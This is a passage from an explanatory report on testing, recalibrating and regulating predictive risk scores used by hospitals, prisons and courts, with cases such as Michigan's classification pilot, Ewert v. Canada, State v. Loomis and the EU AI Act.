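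In a silent trial, nobody acts on the scores, so they can't change the outcomes used to judge them. This makes the trial a cleaner test of calibration than ordinary use, but it also means the trial can't show whether the score helps. Only a randomised trial can show that. When the score is in use, staff may ignore the alerts, trust them too much or respond with a treatment that doesn't work. In the interview with Hendrix, Green says that tools which satisfy the usual measures of accuracy and fairness can still fail because the intended users misunderstand the information or don't want it.

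Silent trials suit hospitals better than parole boards because a hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, while a board must wait years to learn who reoffended.

### How often hospitals run these checks

In 2023, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, according to *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025). The rates were higher in ONC's survey for 2024, in which 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. In the same survey, 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

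Most hospitals now do some testing, but the percentages do not show how good it is. A hospital that compared predictions with outcomes for 80 sepsis patients and one that did so for 800 can both report evaluating accuracy, though only the larger test could show much about a small group of patients.

### Michigan's prison classification pilot

Michigan began piloting a new tool for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026, in selected men's prisons. The state has 26 prisons and more than 32,000 prisoners, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections (2026). The state developed the tool with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation. A prisoner's security level determines how freely he can move, how closely staff supervise him and whether he can take certain vocational or college courses.

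The department expects the system to improve its predictions of future violence by about 30%, according to its announcement, reprinted in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) instead describes the 30% as a planned reduction in the risk of violence. These are different claims, because a better forecast prevents violence only if staff respond to it effectively.

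Even as a claim about prediction, the figure could mean many things. Suppose the old system has an AUC of 0.60 and flags 40 of every 100 prisoners who later become violent. An AUC 30% higher would be 0.78, a large improvement. If the tool's advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.50, were 30% larger than the old system's, its AUC would be only 0.63. If the tool flagged 30% more of the violent prisoners, it would catch 52 of every 100, but the old system could also do that if the department lowered its threshold and accepted more false alarms. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the announcement does not explain how the department calculated the figure. The announcement also does not say what information the tool uses, whether staff can override it or how the department will check for bias. It does not call the tool AI, though Recidiviz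 says its wider platform uses AI.

The objection to using any prediction is weaker here than in parole, because the department has to put every prisoner somewhere and already classifies them. The data are a bigger concern. A prisoner's record of violence depends partly on where he was placed, since a dangerous man under close supervision has fewer chances to attack anyone. A model trained on those records could rate him as safe, just as the pneumonia models rated asthma patients as low risk.

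Violence also varies by prison. Keenan-Kurgan (2026), in *Advocates*, reports that prisons in Michigan's Upper Peninsula hold about a quarter of the state's prisoners but record nearly three quarters of assaults on staff, roughly eight or nine times as many per prisoner as elsewhere in the state. The prisoners there may be more dangerous, or there may be too few staff. If the tool's scores mainly reflect which prison a man is in, it could have a high AUC across the state while ranking the men within each prison badly.

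The department says the new system will use real-time data, which should help when a prisoner's behaviour changes, but not if nobody corrects an old entry. An advocate for prisoners told Daily Press about a man who was refused parole because his file listed him as a gang member. A review found that he had left the gang years before, and he was later released.

The pilot will produce outcomes faster than a parole study could, but perhaps not enough of them. CBS News reports 882 assaults in Michigan prisons in 2025, 355 on staff and 527 on prisoners. If the pilot prisons account for a fifth of these, they would have about 44 in three months. A 30% fall, to 31, could easily be due to chance, but the same percentage fall over a full year, from about 176 to 123, probably would not be. Assaults on staff rose by 19% from 2024 to 2025, so the department will also need similar prisons outside the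 pilot for comparison.

For outsiders to judge the tool, the department would need to publish:

- what counts as violence, who records it, and over what period the tool predicts it;
- the inputs, how often staff update each one, and how a prisoner can correct a mistake;
- the measure behind the 30%, with the results of the old and new systems on the same prisoners, none of whom the developers used to build the tool;
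- the number of violent prisoners in that test, and the AUC within each prison;
- calibration and false positive rates by race, age and current security level, with margins of error;
- how the developers allowed for the effect of past placement on violence;
- the threshold for each security level, and the rate of violence it corresponds to;
- how often staff override the tool, in which direction, and what happens afterwards;
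- the pilot's results beside those of the comparison prisons, and the result that would lead the department to abandon the tool.

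## Correcting a mismatch

When a local test shows that a score is wrong, the agency can sometimes correct the score instead of abandoning it. The right correction depends on what differs between the training data and the new setting, and a poorly chosen one can make an accurate score inaccurate.

| Correction | What it repairs | Local data needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme | Scores and outcomes | Some inputs have a different effect locally |
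| Base-rate correction | An outcome that is more or less common | The base rate | The mix of people has changed |
| Reweighting | A different mix of people | Inputs only | Similar people behave differently |
| Retraining | Inputs with a different effect | Inputs and outcomes for many people | There are too few local cases |
| Group thresholds or models | Scores that mean different things for different groups | Scores or inputs, and outcomes, for each group | A group is small, or the law forbids it |
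| Declining to score | People unlike anyone in the training data | Inputs only | Familiar-looking people behave differently |

None of these repairs a faulty label, which developers have to replace, or fills in outcomes that nobody observed.

### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its output. Researchers collect scores and outcomes for local people and use them to estimate an intercept, a, and a slope, b:

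log(corrected odds) = a + b × log(original odds)

If the scores were already calibrated, a would be 0 and b would be 1, as Martin, Mamas and colleagues explain in *A multiple-model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* (2017). A slope (b) below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, for example, scores of 10%, 50% and 90% become 14%, 38% and 69%. As long as b is positive, people stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

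A cruder method divides every probability by the ratio of predicted to actual cases. *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations* used this method in one of its two corrections of heart-risk formulas for Chinese adults. It works when a model overestimates risk. But if a model predicts only half the actual cases, a person who scored 60% would end up at 120%. Correcting the odds instead of the probabilities avoids this problem.

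Recalibration can fix large errors. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) give the example of APACHE III-j, an American model that predicts death in intensive care. It overestimated Japanese patients' risk of death more than twofold, and its predictions improved after researchers recalibrated it on Japanese data.

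However, recalibration can't correct errors that cancel out. Suppose a tool gives a score of 30% to 100 people from a city and 100 from the countryside, and 20 of the city people and 40 of the country people reoffend. The average score matches the overall reoffending rate, so recalibration changes nothing. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* therefore describes recalibrated scores as having only "weak" calibration. "Strong" calibration would mean accurate probabilities for every combination of inputs, which the paper describes as unattainable in practice.

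An agency with few local cases may prefer to estimate only the intercept. Elayan and colleagues compared the options in 2,592 simulated scenarios. Estimating only the intercept worked poorly when the effects of the inputs had changed, but estimating the slope as well made calibration less stable. Both methods often did better than a new model fitted only to local cases.

### Changes in the base rate and in the mix of people

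The imported parole score whose odds were four times too high needed only a base-rate correction:

corrected odds = original odds × (odds at the local base rate / odds at the training base rate)

An agency can apply this correction without knowing any individual's outcome, but it is the wrong one if the base rate differs only because the mix of people differs.

Suppose 80% of the people in the training data are young and 20% are old. Half of the young people reoffended and 10% of the old people did, so the base rate is 42%. In the new setting, 30% of people are young and 70% are old. If people of each age behave as before, the base rate will be 22%, and a model that gives young people 50% and old people 10% will still be right. But if the agency notices only the lower base rate and corrects for it, those scores will fall to 28% and 4%. The model will then predict that 11% of people will reoffend,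 about half the true rate.

Reweighting is the better method here. When developers fit the model, they give each training case a weight:

weight = share of such people in the new setting / share in the training data

Each young person gets a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and each old person gets 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. The 800 young people then count as 300 and the 200 old people as 700, so the expected rate is (300 × 50% + 700 × 10%) / 1,000, or 22%. A model that doesn't use age would give everyone a score of 42% without the weights and 22% with them. The weights don't improve a model that already gives the right score for each age.

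Reweighting makes estimates less precise. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 2,562.5 ≈ 390

The effective sample shrinks because most of the total weight now falls on 200 old people, only 20 of whom reoffended.

Reweighting also can't detect a change in behaviour, because it uses the traits of people in the new setting but not their outcomes. If 25% of old people in the new setting reoffend, the true rate is 32.5%, but the reweighted model still predicts 22%. If the training data had contained no old people, no weight could have made up for their absence.

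When a score uses many inputs, developers can't count every kind of person, so they train another model to estimate how closely each training case resembles people in the new setting, and use its estimates to set the weights. In simulations by Elayan and colleagues, a version of this method performed consistently under many kinds of change, so they recommend it when nobody knows what has changed. But they developed that version themselves, and unlike the simple version, it also learns from local outcomes.

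### Retraining on local data

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a set of reporting guidelines, notes that researchers may have to re-estimate a model's weights if its inputs have different effects in the new setting. They can revise the existing model by multiplying every old weight by the same factor and adding an adjustment for each input, or they can develop a new model.

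Both approaches need many local cases. Martin and colleagues simulated a new population with only 200 cases, about 50 of which had the outcome. They also had five existing models, each built on data from 5,000 people from another population. The table shows the AUCs on new people.

| Method | Inputs have the same effects everywhere | Effects differ greatly |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the weights of one existing model | 0.677 | 0.722 |
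| Fit a new model | 0.681 | 0.760 |
| Combine the five existing models | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| Combine them and revise the weights | 0.707 | 0.769 |

The figures can be compared only within a column, because outcomes were easier to predict when the effects differed. With so few local cases, fitting a new model was worthwhile only if the existing models came from very different populations. The last method did well in both situations because it penalises adjustments, so it changes the existing models only as much as the local data justify.

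Sometimes the local data exist but nobody has labelled them. Prisons in Catalonia have used a score called RisCanvi since 2009 to help staff advise on parole and conditions of imprisonment. Its label records whether a person returned to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Labelling cases by hand is slow, because some people return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, turned the legal rules into a program and corrected it until its labels matched those of government researchers. This gave them labelled data on 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi's developers had used.

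In a test on 1,881 people released in 2019, new models missed an average of 17.0% of those who reoffended, whereas RisCanvi had missed 84.3%. But the false positive rate rose from 5.2% to 43.0%, so much of the difference comes from how readily each model flags people. Because the comparison uses only one threshold for each model, it doesn't show how much the new weights improved the ranking of people by risk.

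A hospital with few cases can also add cases from other hospitals to its training data, but this may help some patients and harm others. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained intensive care models on 1,000 cases from each of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 cases from another hospital. For Black patients, the best choice of hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Neither the number of Black patients at the other hospital nor their similarity to the local ones predicted which choice would help.

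Tan and colleagues conclude that recalibrating after adding data improves the worst results. Their figures support this only for White patients, whose worst result improved from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The worst result worsened for Black patients, from a loss of 4.1 points to a loss of 5.9, and for patients of other races, from a loss of 3.4 to a loss of 13.0. Chance may explain much of this variation. Each test used 400 patients, so a test at a hospital where 7% of patients are Black would include only about 28 Black patients.

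### Separate thresholds or models for different groups

A score may be right on average but mean different things for different groups. In Broward County, a high COMPAS rating meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man, so a single threshold held women to a stricter standard. The county could have recalibrated the scores separately for each sex, or set a higher threshold for women. Separate recalibration can also improve the AUC because, unlike recalibrating everyone together, it can change how men and women rank relative to each other.

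Separate thresholds are harder to justify when the scores are already calibrated for each group and the aim is to equalise error rates. Suppose men reoffend more often than women, and a court wants the same false positive rate for both. It might detain men who score above 45% and women who score above 30%. It would then release a man with a 40% risk and detain a woman with the same risk.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* suggests that the choice between calibrated scores and equal error rates should depend on the problem. If some ethnic groups already wait longer than others in an emergency department, calibration matters most, because a score that is too low for one group would push its patients further back in the queue. If the main danger is sending home patients who need a bed, the hospital should instead make sure the false negative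 rate is low in every group.

In the United States, a public body that treats people differently by race must meet the strictest standard of constitutional review, even when correcting an error. Courts allow somewhat more room for distinctions by sex. There is also a moral objection to making someone's liberty depend on a trait they did not choose. But using a single threshold doesn't avoid that objection if the score is miscalibrated, as it was for women in Broward County.

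Training a separate model for each group also leaves each model with fewer cases to learn from. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* warns that separate models by race may fit chance patterns or be miscalibrated, and that race-specific thresholds often reduce inequities only partly. A compromise is to share most of the weights across groups and give each group its own intercept.

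### Whether fairness corrections work at other hospitals

Developers can also try to reduce differences in error rates between groups during training. They may give more weight to a group that has few cases or large errors. They may also train a second model to guess a patient's group from the diagnostic model's internal representation of an image, and adjust the diagnostic model until the second model guesses badly.

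*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods by training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. On new images from the same source, the best corrected models removed much of the difference in error rates between groups with little loss of AUC. The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States.

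Models with high AUCs in Boston also tended to have high AUCs elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient trait, such as age or race. In eight, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston clearly tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere. In three, this relationship was weak. In the other five it was reversed, so the fairest model in Boston would tend to be less fair at other hospitals.

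Moving a model to a new setting can open a gap between groups by increasing its errors more for one group than for another. One model, trained on Stanford X-rays to recognise healthy patients, had almost equal error rates for men and women at Stanford. In Boston, the share of ill patients it wrongly classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Developers usually can't test a model at every hospital that might buy it, so Yang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose one using only the original data. They got smaller gaps elsewhere by choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about the patient's group than by choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

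This rule could do harm if developers take it too far. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing all information about group membership must cause errors when base rates differ. Suppose 40% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have a disease. A model with no information about age has to flag the same share of each group. If it flags 25%, it misses at least 15 ill people in every 100 older patients and wrongly flags at least 15 healthy people in every 100 younger ones.

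Parikh and colleagues exaggerated the differences in base rates between groups, then removed as much group information as they could. The removal widened the gap in error rates on four of seven prediction tasks. It narrowed the gap on COMPAS data and on both chest X-ray tasks, which is consistent with Yang's results. But it also made calibration more unequal on the X-rays, and some group information remained, so these results don't contradict the proof.

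A more limited correction worked better. It makes the groups look alike to the model only among people with the same outcome, so the groups' base rates can still differ. On the COMPAS data, it cut the gap in error rates from 15 percentage points to 4, while the AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. In theory, it should still work in a place where only the base rates differ. But if one group tends to be more severely ill, the model may have to give a severely ill patient from that group the same score as a moderately ill patient from another.

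Other evidence suggests that developers should first find out what causes the gap. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* found that nine models' diagnoses barely depended on patients' sex and race, even though the models' representations revealed both. Removing three patient attributes lowered the AUC by 0.026 without detectably narrowing the gaps by sex or age.

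*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) studied models that outline the heart in MRI scans. Training on extra copies of scans from the under-represented group did not narrow the performance gap between groups on an outside dataset. Cropping the images, a correction based on the cause of the bias, still improved performance for both groups on that dataset.

These studies all used stored images, and evidence from live use is scarce. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies in its field and found none that had prospectively validated a fairness correction.

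### Declining to score unfamiliar people

If the training data contains nobody like the person being assessed, it may be safest not to give a score. Software can apply a simple rule, such as refusing to score anyone older than the oldest training case, or use a model that estimates how unusual someone's inputs are.

The parole tool from State A was trained on data that included no prisoners over 60. If it did not score prisoners over 60 in State B, its error rate among the people it did score would fall from 38% to 35%. But one in five prisoners there would have no score, and the tool would still make more mistakes in State B than in State A about people aged 30 to 60, even though their inputs resemble the training data.

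The agency also needs a way to decide cases without a score. In Louisiana, where only prisoners with a low-risk rating can have a parole hearing, someone without a score might lose the chance of parole. A hospital can ask a doctor to assess the patient, although this will happen most often to patients from groups that are rare in the training data.

Buyers should therefore ask how often a tool declines a case and how accurate it is on the cases it accepts. Of the 12 studies in the fetal ultrasound review that covered devices regulators had cleared or certified, only four had published both calibration and accuracy on accepted cases.

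### When equally accurate models disagree

Even after an agency corrects its data, several models may fit equally well and give the same person different scores. Two models that each classify 70 of 100 people correctly could disagree about as many as 60 of them if their errors involve different people. A prisoner's rating could then depend on which model the developers happened to choose.

Singh and Castillo measured how often 78 simple scoring models in Catalonia agreed about the same person. The models had similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models chosen at random agreed 91% of the time, whereas models that are wrong about a third of the time might agree only 55% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, even though their weights differed considerably. Most of the disagreements concerned people close to the threshold.

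For these people, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score that any of the models gives. They cite the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Prisoners rarely know how a score works, so they can't point out that an equally good model would have rated them lower. Under this rule, they get the lower score without having to appeal.

The rule also gives a low rating to more people who go on to reoffend. Compared with the average single model without the search for smaller group gaps, it reduced the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, that means about 200 fewer people wrongly flagged and about 77 more reoffenders missed. The trade-off is worthwhile only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

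A single model with a higher threshold might achieve a similar result. Singh and Castillo compared their rule with combining the models' answers, choosing a model at random, and using the highest score, but those comparisons don't settle this. They also acknowledge that the rule may have done well partly because their training data included recent reoffenders but not people who had recently left prison and stayed out of trouble.

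Adding a model to the collection can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so an agency that adopted the rule would have to fix the collection in advance. Otherwise, it could make the scores more lenient just by adding models. Singh and Castillo recommend the rule only for decisions that punish. In a care management programme, using the lowest score would deny help to the patients about whom the models disagree.

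## What courts and regulators require

Hospitals and prison services can test and correct a score voluntarily, but the Dutch probation service used OxRec for seven years without revalidating it. Laws that require such checks differ in who has to act. Canada's Supreme Court placed the burden on the prison service, Wisconsin's Supreme Court left it to the sentencing judge, and the European Union is placing it mainly on developers. One test of each rule is whether it would have caught a documented failure before anyone relied on the score.

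### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, objected to five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Officials considered the results when they set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

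A federal statute requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached this duty.

An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools gave wrong results for Indigenous people. That would have been very hard to show, because the service had never done the research, and his own expert said that any cultural bias might be tolerable or profound. The Supreme Court held that he didn't need to prove the tools inaccurate. It was enough that the service had known of credible doubts since 2000 and had done nothing to resolve them. The service had investigated some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners. To keep using these five,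 it would at least have to find out whether, and by how much, their accuracy varied between cultures.

The government argued that the statute required only accurate record-keeping, and the two dissenting judges agreed. On that reading, the service would have to copy a test score correctly into the file but would not have to check whether the test worked. The majority replied that because the government itself defended the tools as objective and scientific, there was even more reason to expect the service to check them.

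The court declared only that the service had broken the law. It did not cancel any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's order against using his results, and he would have to start new proceedings to seek either. His constitutional claims did require evidence of what the tools got wrong, and they failed without it. Reaching this ruling had taken him 18 years. In 2005 the service told him it was reviewing its tools, and the courts then dismissed an earlier case as premature because of that review. The trial judge found no evidence that the service had ever completed the review.

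Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* has since tested Static-99R, the revised version of one of the five tools, on men convicted of sexual crimes. Over ten years, its AUC was 0.66 for 375 Indigenous men and 0.72 for 848 White men, and its predicted reoffending rates were close to the Indigenous men's actual rates. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of cultural bias. The gap in AUC could be due to chance in samples of this size, but the true gap could also be twice as large. All the men had already been classed as high risk or high need, so the result may not hold for others. One of the researchers, R. Karl Hanson, had helped to develop the original Static-99.

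The same study did not support using a related tool, Static-2002R, on Indigenous men. The tool's AUC for them was 0.61, and it overestimated how many would reoffend. That result is based on only 101 men, but complying with the duty in *Ewert* should reveal this kind of mismatch.

The prison service has also re-examined its Custody Rating Scale, which helps to set a new prisoner's security level and was not among the five tools. It reported in *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) that the scale "continues to hold predictive validity" for Indigenous men. The scale could still be unfair to them, because it could rank them correctly and yet place too many of them in high security. A Federal Court class action makes a related complaint. According to Indigenous Watchdog, it followed a Globe and Mail investigation which found that the scale rated racialised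 prisoners and women more harshly than it should have.

A duty like Canada's would probably have required the Dutch probation service to investigate the 2020 warning about ethnic profiling. It might not have exposed the swapped formulas, because a validation study would catch a software error only if it used the scores officers saw.

### State v. Loomis

Two years before *Ewert*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a similar gap in the evidence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating at sentencing and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its formula was a trade secret, that the score was based on a group's behaviour, and that it took his sex into account.

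The court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. This is nearly the opposite of Louisiana's parole law, under which a moderate TIGER rating alone rules out a hearing. The court also ordered that any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score warn the judge that:

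- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the inputs;
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population;
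- its developers designed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The fourth warning describes almost the same problem as *Ewert*, a lack of research on the relevant population. That lack put Canada's prison service in breach of its duty, while the Wisconsin court required only that the judge be told about it. The court said the warning could change if someone completed a local study, but it did not order one.

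The *Harvard Law Review* (2017) objected in an unsigned comment that the warnings don't show how strong the criticisms are, and that judges lack the information to evaluate a risk tool but face pressure to use it anyway. The first objection is the most serious, because a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders cannot tell whether to discount a high score slightly, heavily or not at all. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

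The warnings are defensible because the court had no practical way to validate COMPAS, and judges are better off knowing that a score has not been tested locally. But the warnings would not have alerted judges to a fault that nobody had measured. In Broward County, a high rating meant a lower risk for women than for men, and Wisconsin's warnings do not mention sex. The court accepted the use of sex because it was supposed to make the score more accurate, without evidence from Wisconsin on whether it did.

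### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses context mismatch more directly than either judgment. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Developers must check the data for biases and gaps, and state what they assume the data measure.

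The high-risk list includes tools that help law enforcement bodies assess the risk of reoffending. In health care, it covers emergency triage, public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for services, and the pricing of health insurance. Software that counts as a medical device is also high-risk if an outside body must certify it. A private hospital's score for choosing patients for extra care could fall outside all these categories.

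None of these data requirements applies yet. For the listed uses, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The regulation's stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

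The same amendment could make some faults easier to find. European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which can prevent an agency from checking whether a score treats groups differently. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems. A probation service could therefore use ethnicity data to test a tool's calibration across ethnic groups, but the permission does not require it to.

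Complying with Article 10 of the EU AI Act would probably have exposed some of OxRec's problems. Showing that Swedish data suited Dutch offenders would have required comparing the inputs, and 11 of the 13 had different definitions. A lenient reviewer might still have accepted the tool because its developers had tested it on more than 15,000 Dutch people. The reviewer might also not have been independent, since the Act lets providers of reoffending tools assess their own compliance. The swapped formulas were not a data problem, so finding them would have depended on the Act's separate rules on testing and accuracy.

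For a score that predicts spending, the most useful part of Article 10 is the duty to state what the data are supposed to measure. A developer would have to write down that it uses spending as a measure of illness, and a hospital could then question that assumption. The duty helps only if the score is on the high-risk list and someone checks what the developer wrote.

### Two gaps in the Act's coverage of OxRec

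The Dutch Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system, but in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, written before the July amendment, it expected most of the requirements to apply only from 2 August 2030. The Act gives public bodies extra time for systems that were already in use, unless they significantly change the system's design after the main rules take effect. A service that retrained OxRec on Dutch data could therefore face the requirements sooner than one that kept the Swedish weights.

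The Inspectorate noted that organisations already had one duty in force, to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it responsibly. The July amendment weakened even this duty, and organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

The other gap concerns what counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to "infer" from its inputs how to generate an output. The probation service argued that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (2026), Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues reject that argument because the definition says only that a system may adapt after it enters use. They find it harder to decide whether OxRec infers anything, because its weights come from Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s.

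The Inspectorate reasoned that OxRec infers, because a computer estimated its weights from labelled records, as in machine learning. People chose OxRec's inputs and how they combine, whereas a neural network can find combinations that nobody specified. This difference could count against the Inspectorate's reasoning, but Bijlsma and colleagues point out that naive Bayes, a common method for filtering spam, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. They conclude that no principled line separates the two fields' methods. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad definition but are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

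A broad definition could bring many ordinary statistical methods in education, finance and medicine under the Act, while a narrow one would exclude scores that affect people's liberty, even though the Act expressly lists reoffending tools as high-risk.

The Inspectorate's distinction is hard to defend. It excluded STATIC-99R and two related tools for sexual offences because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that the exception for human-made rules seems to be meant for simple software, such as a program that filters a customer database, and that these tools also rest on statistical research. If the Inspectorate is right, the Act will cover OxRec but not STATIC-99R, whose data go back to 1957, or the two related tools, which have no Dutch validation. Coverage would then depend on how the developers calculated the weights, even though the danger to offenders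 is that the weights don't fit them.

The Dutch case also shows that a legal requirement may achieve little without inspection. European data protection law already required an assessment of OxRec's privacy risks, because the tool profiles people. The service had assessed its advisory process as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms. The Inspectorate's investigation, its first into any algorithm, came more than seven years after the service adopted the tool.

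Equality law also applied. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use them only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the prediction and no reasonable alternative exists. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying it barely changed the result, but a small effect makes the score harder to justify under this test. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), a record of answers to parliament, the state secretary for justice said in March that the service was examining OxRec for discriminatory elements. The service would remove inputs only if they led to unjustified distinctions, and the government expected to report on progress in the autumn.

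### Non-discrimination in American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this prohibition to tools that support decisions about patient care. Hospitals and insurers that use such tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

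This part of the rule still stands. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. The health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them, as LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports. The department said in its notice that the rest of the 2024 rule remained in force, according to PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*.

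The rule requires organisations to look for tools whose inputs measure a protected trait, such as race or age, and then to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This check would have identified the old kidney equation, which openly adjusted for race. The check is a poor way to find the fault in the care management score, which used age and sex but not race. A hospital should have flagged the score for those two inputs, but someone checking them would have had no particular reason to ask whether spending was a fair measure of illness. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are, but a patient or regulator can rarely invoke it until someone has measured the harm.

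### Disclosure rules for medical record software

A second American rule could have helped hospitals ask better questions. In January 2024, ONC (2024) required developers of certified health software to disclose how the predictive tools they supply with it work. This information, often called a "model card", includes the tool's purpose and inputs, how relevant its training data are to the intended setting, and how it performed in tests. A developer that has no external validation to report must say so.

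A card of this kind would have given hospitals several reasons to doubt the first Epic Sepsis Model. It would have shown that the model used antibiotic orders as an input and that no outside test was available. If it had described the label properly, it would also have shown that the label came from billing codes. But the card would have included Epic's own, more favourable test results, and a busy hospital might have looked no further. Disclosure can expose a fault before use only if the buyer has someone who understands the card and is willing to delay the purchase.

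The office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed a rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that would end the model card requirement, remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria for health software, and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office says that the cards have not shown clinical usefulness and that the White House wants less regulation of AI. The first reason deserves some weight, because the cards can't protect patients if nobody reads them. But developers had to provide the cards starting only in January 2025, and the office proposed dropping them that December, which left little time to find out whether they helped.

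ASTP/ONC took comments on the change until 27 February 2026 and still described it as a proposal in August. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their existing model cards until the change becomes final.

Hospitals could ask for the same information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) recommends this as federal requirements shrink, and offers model clauses and a checklist to complete before buying. A large hospital system may be able to insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power with its medical records vendor and is less likely to have enough patients to test the score itself.
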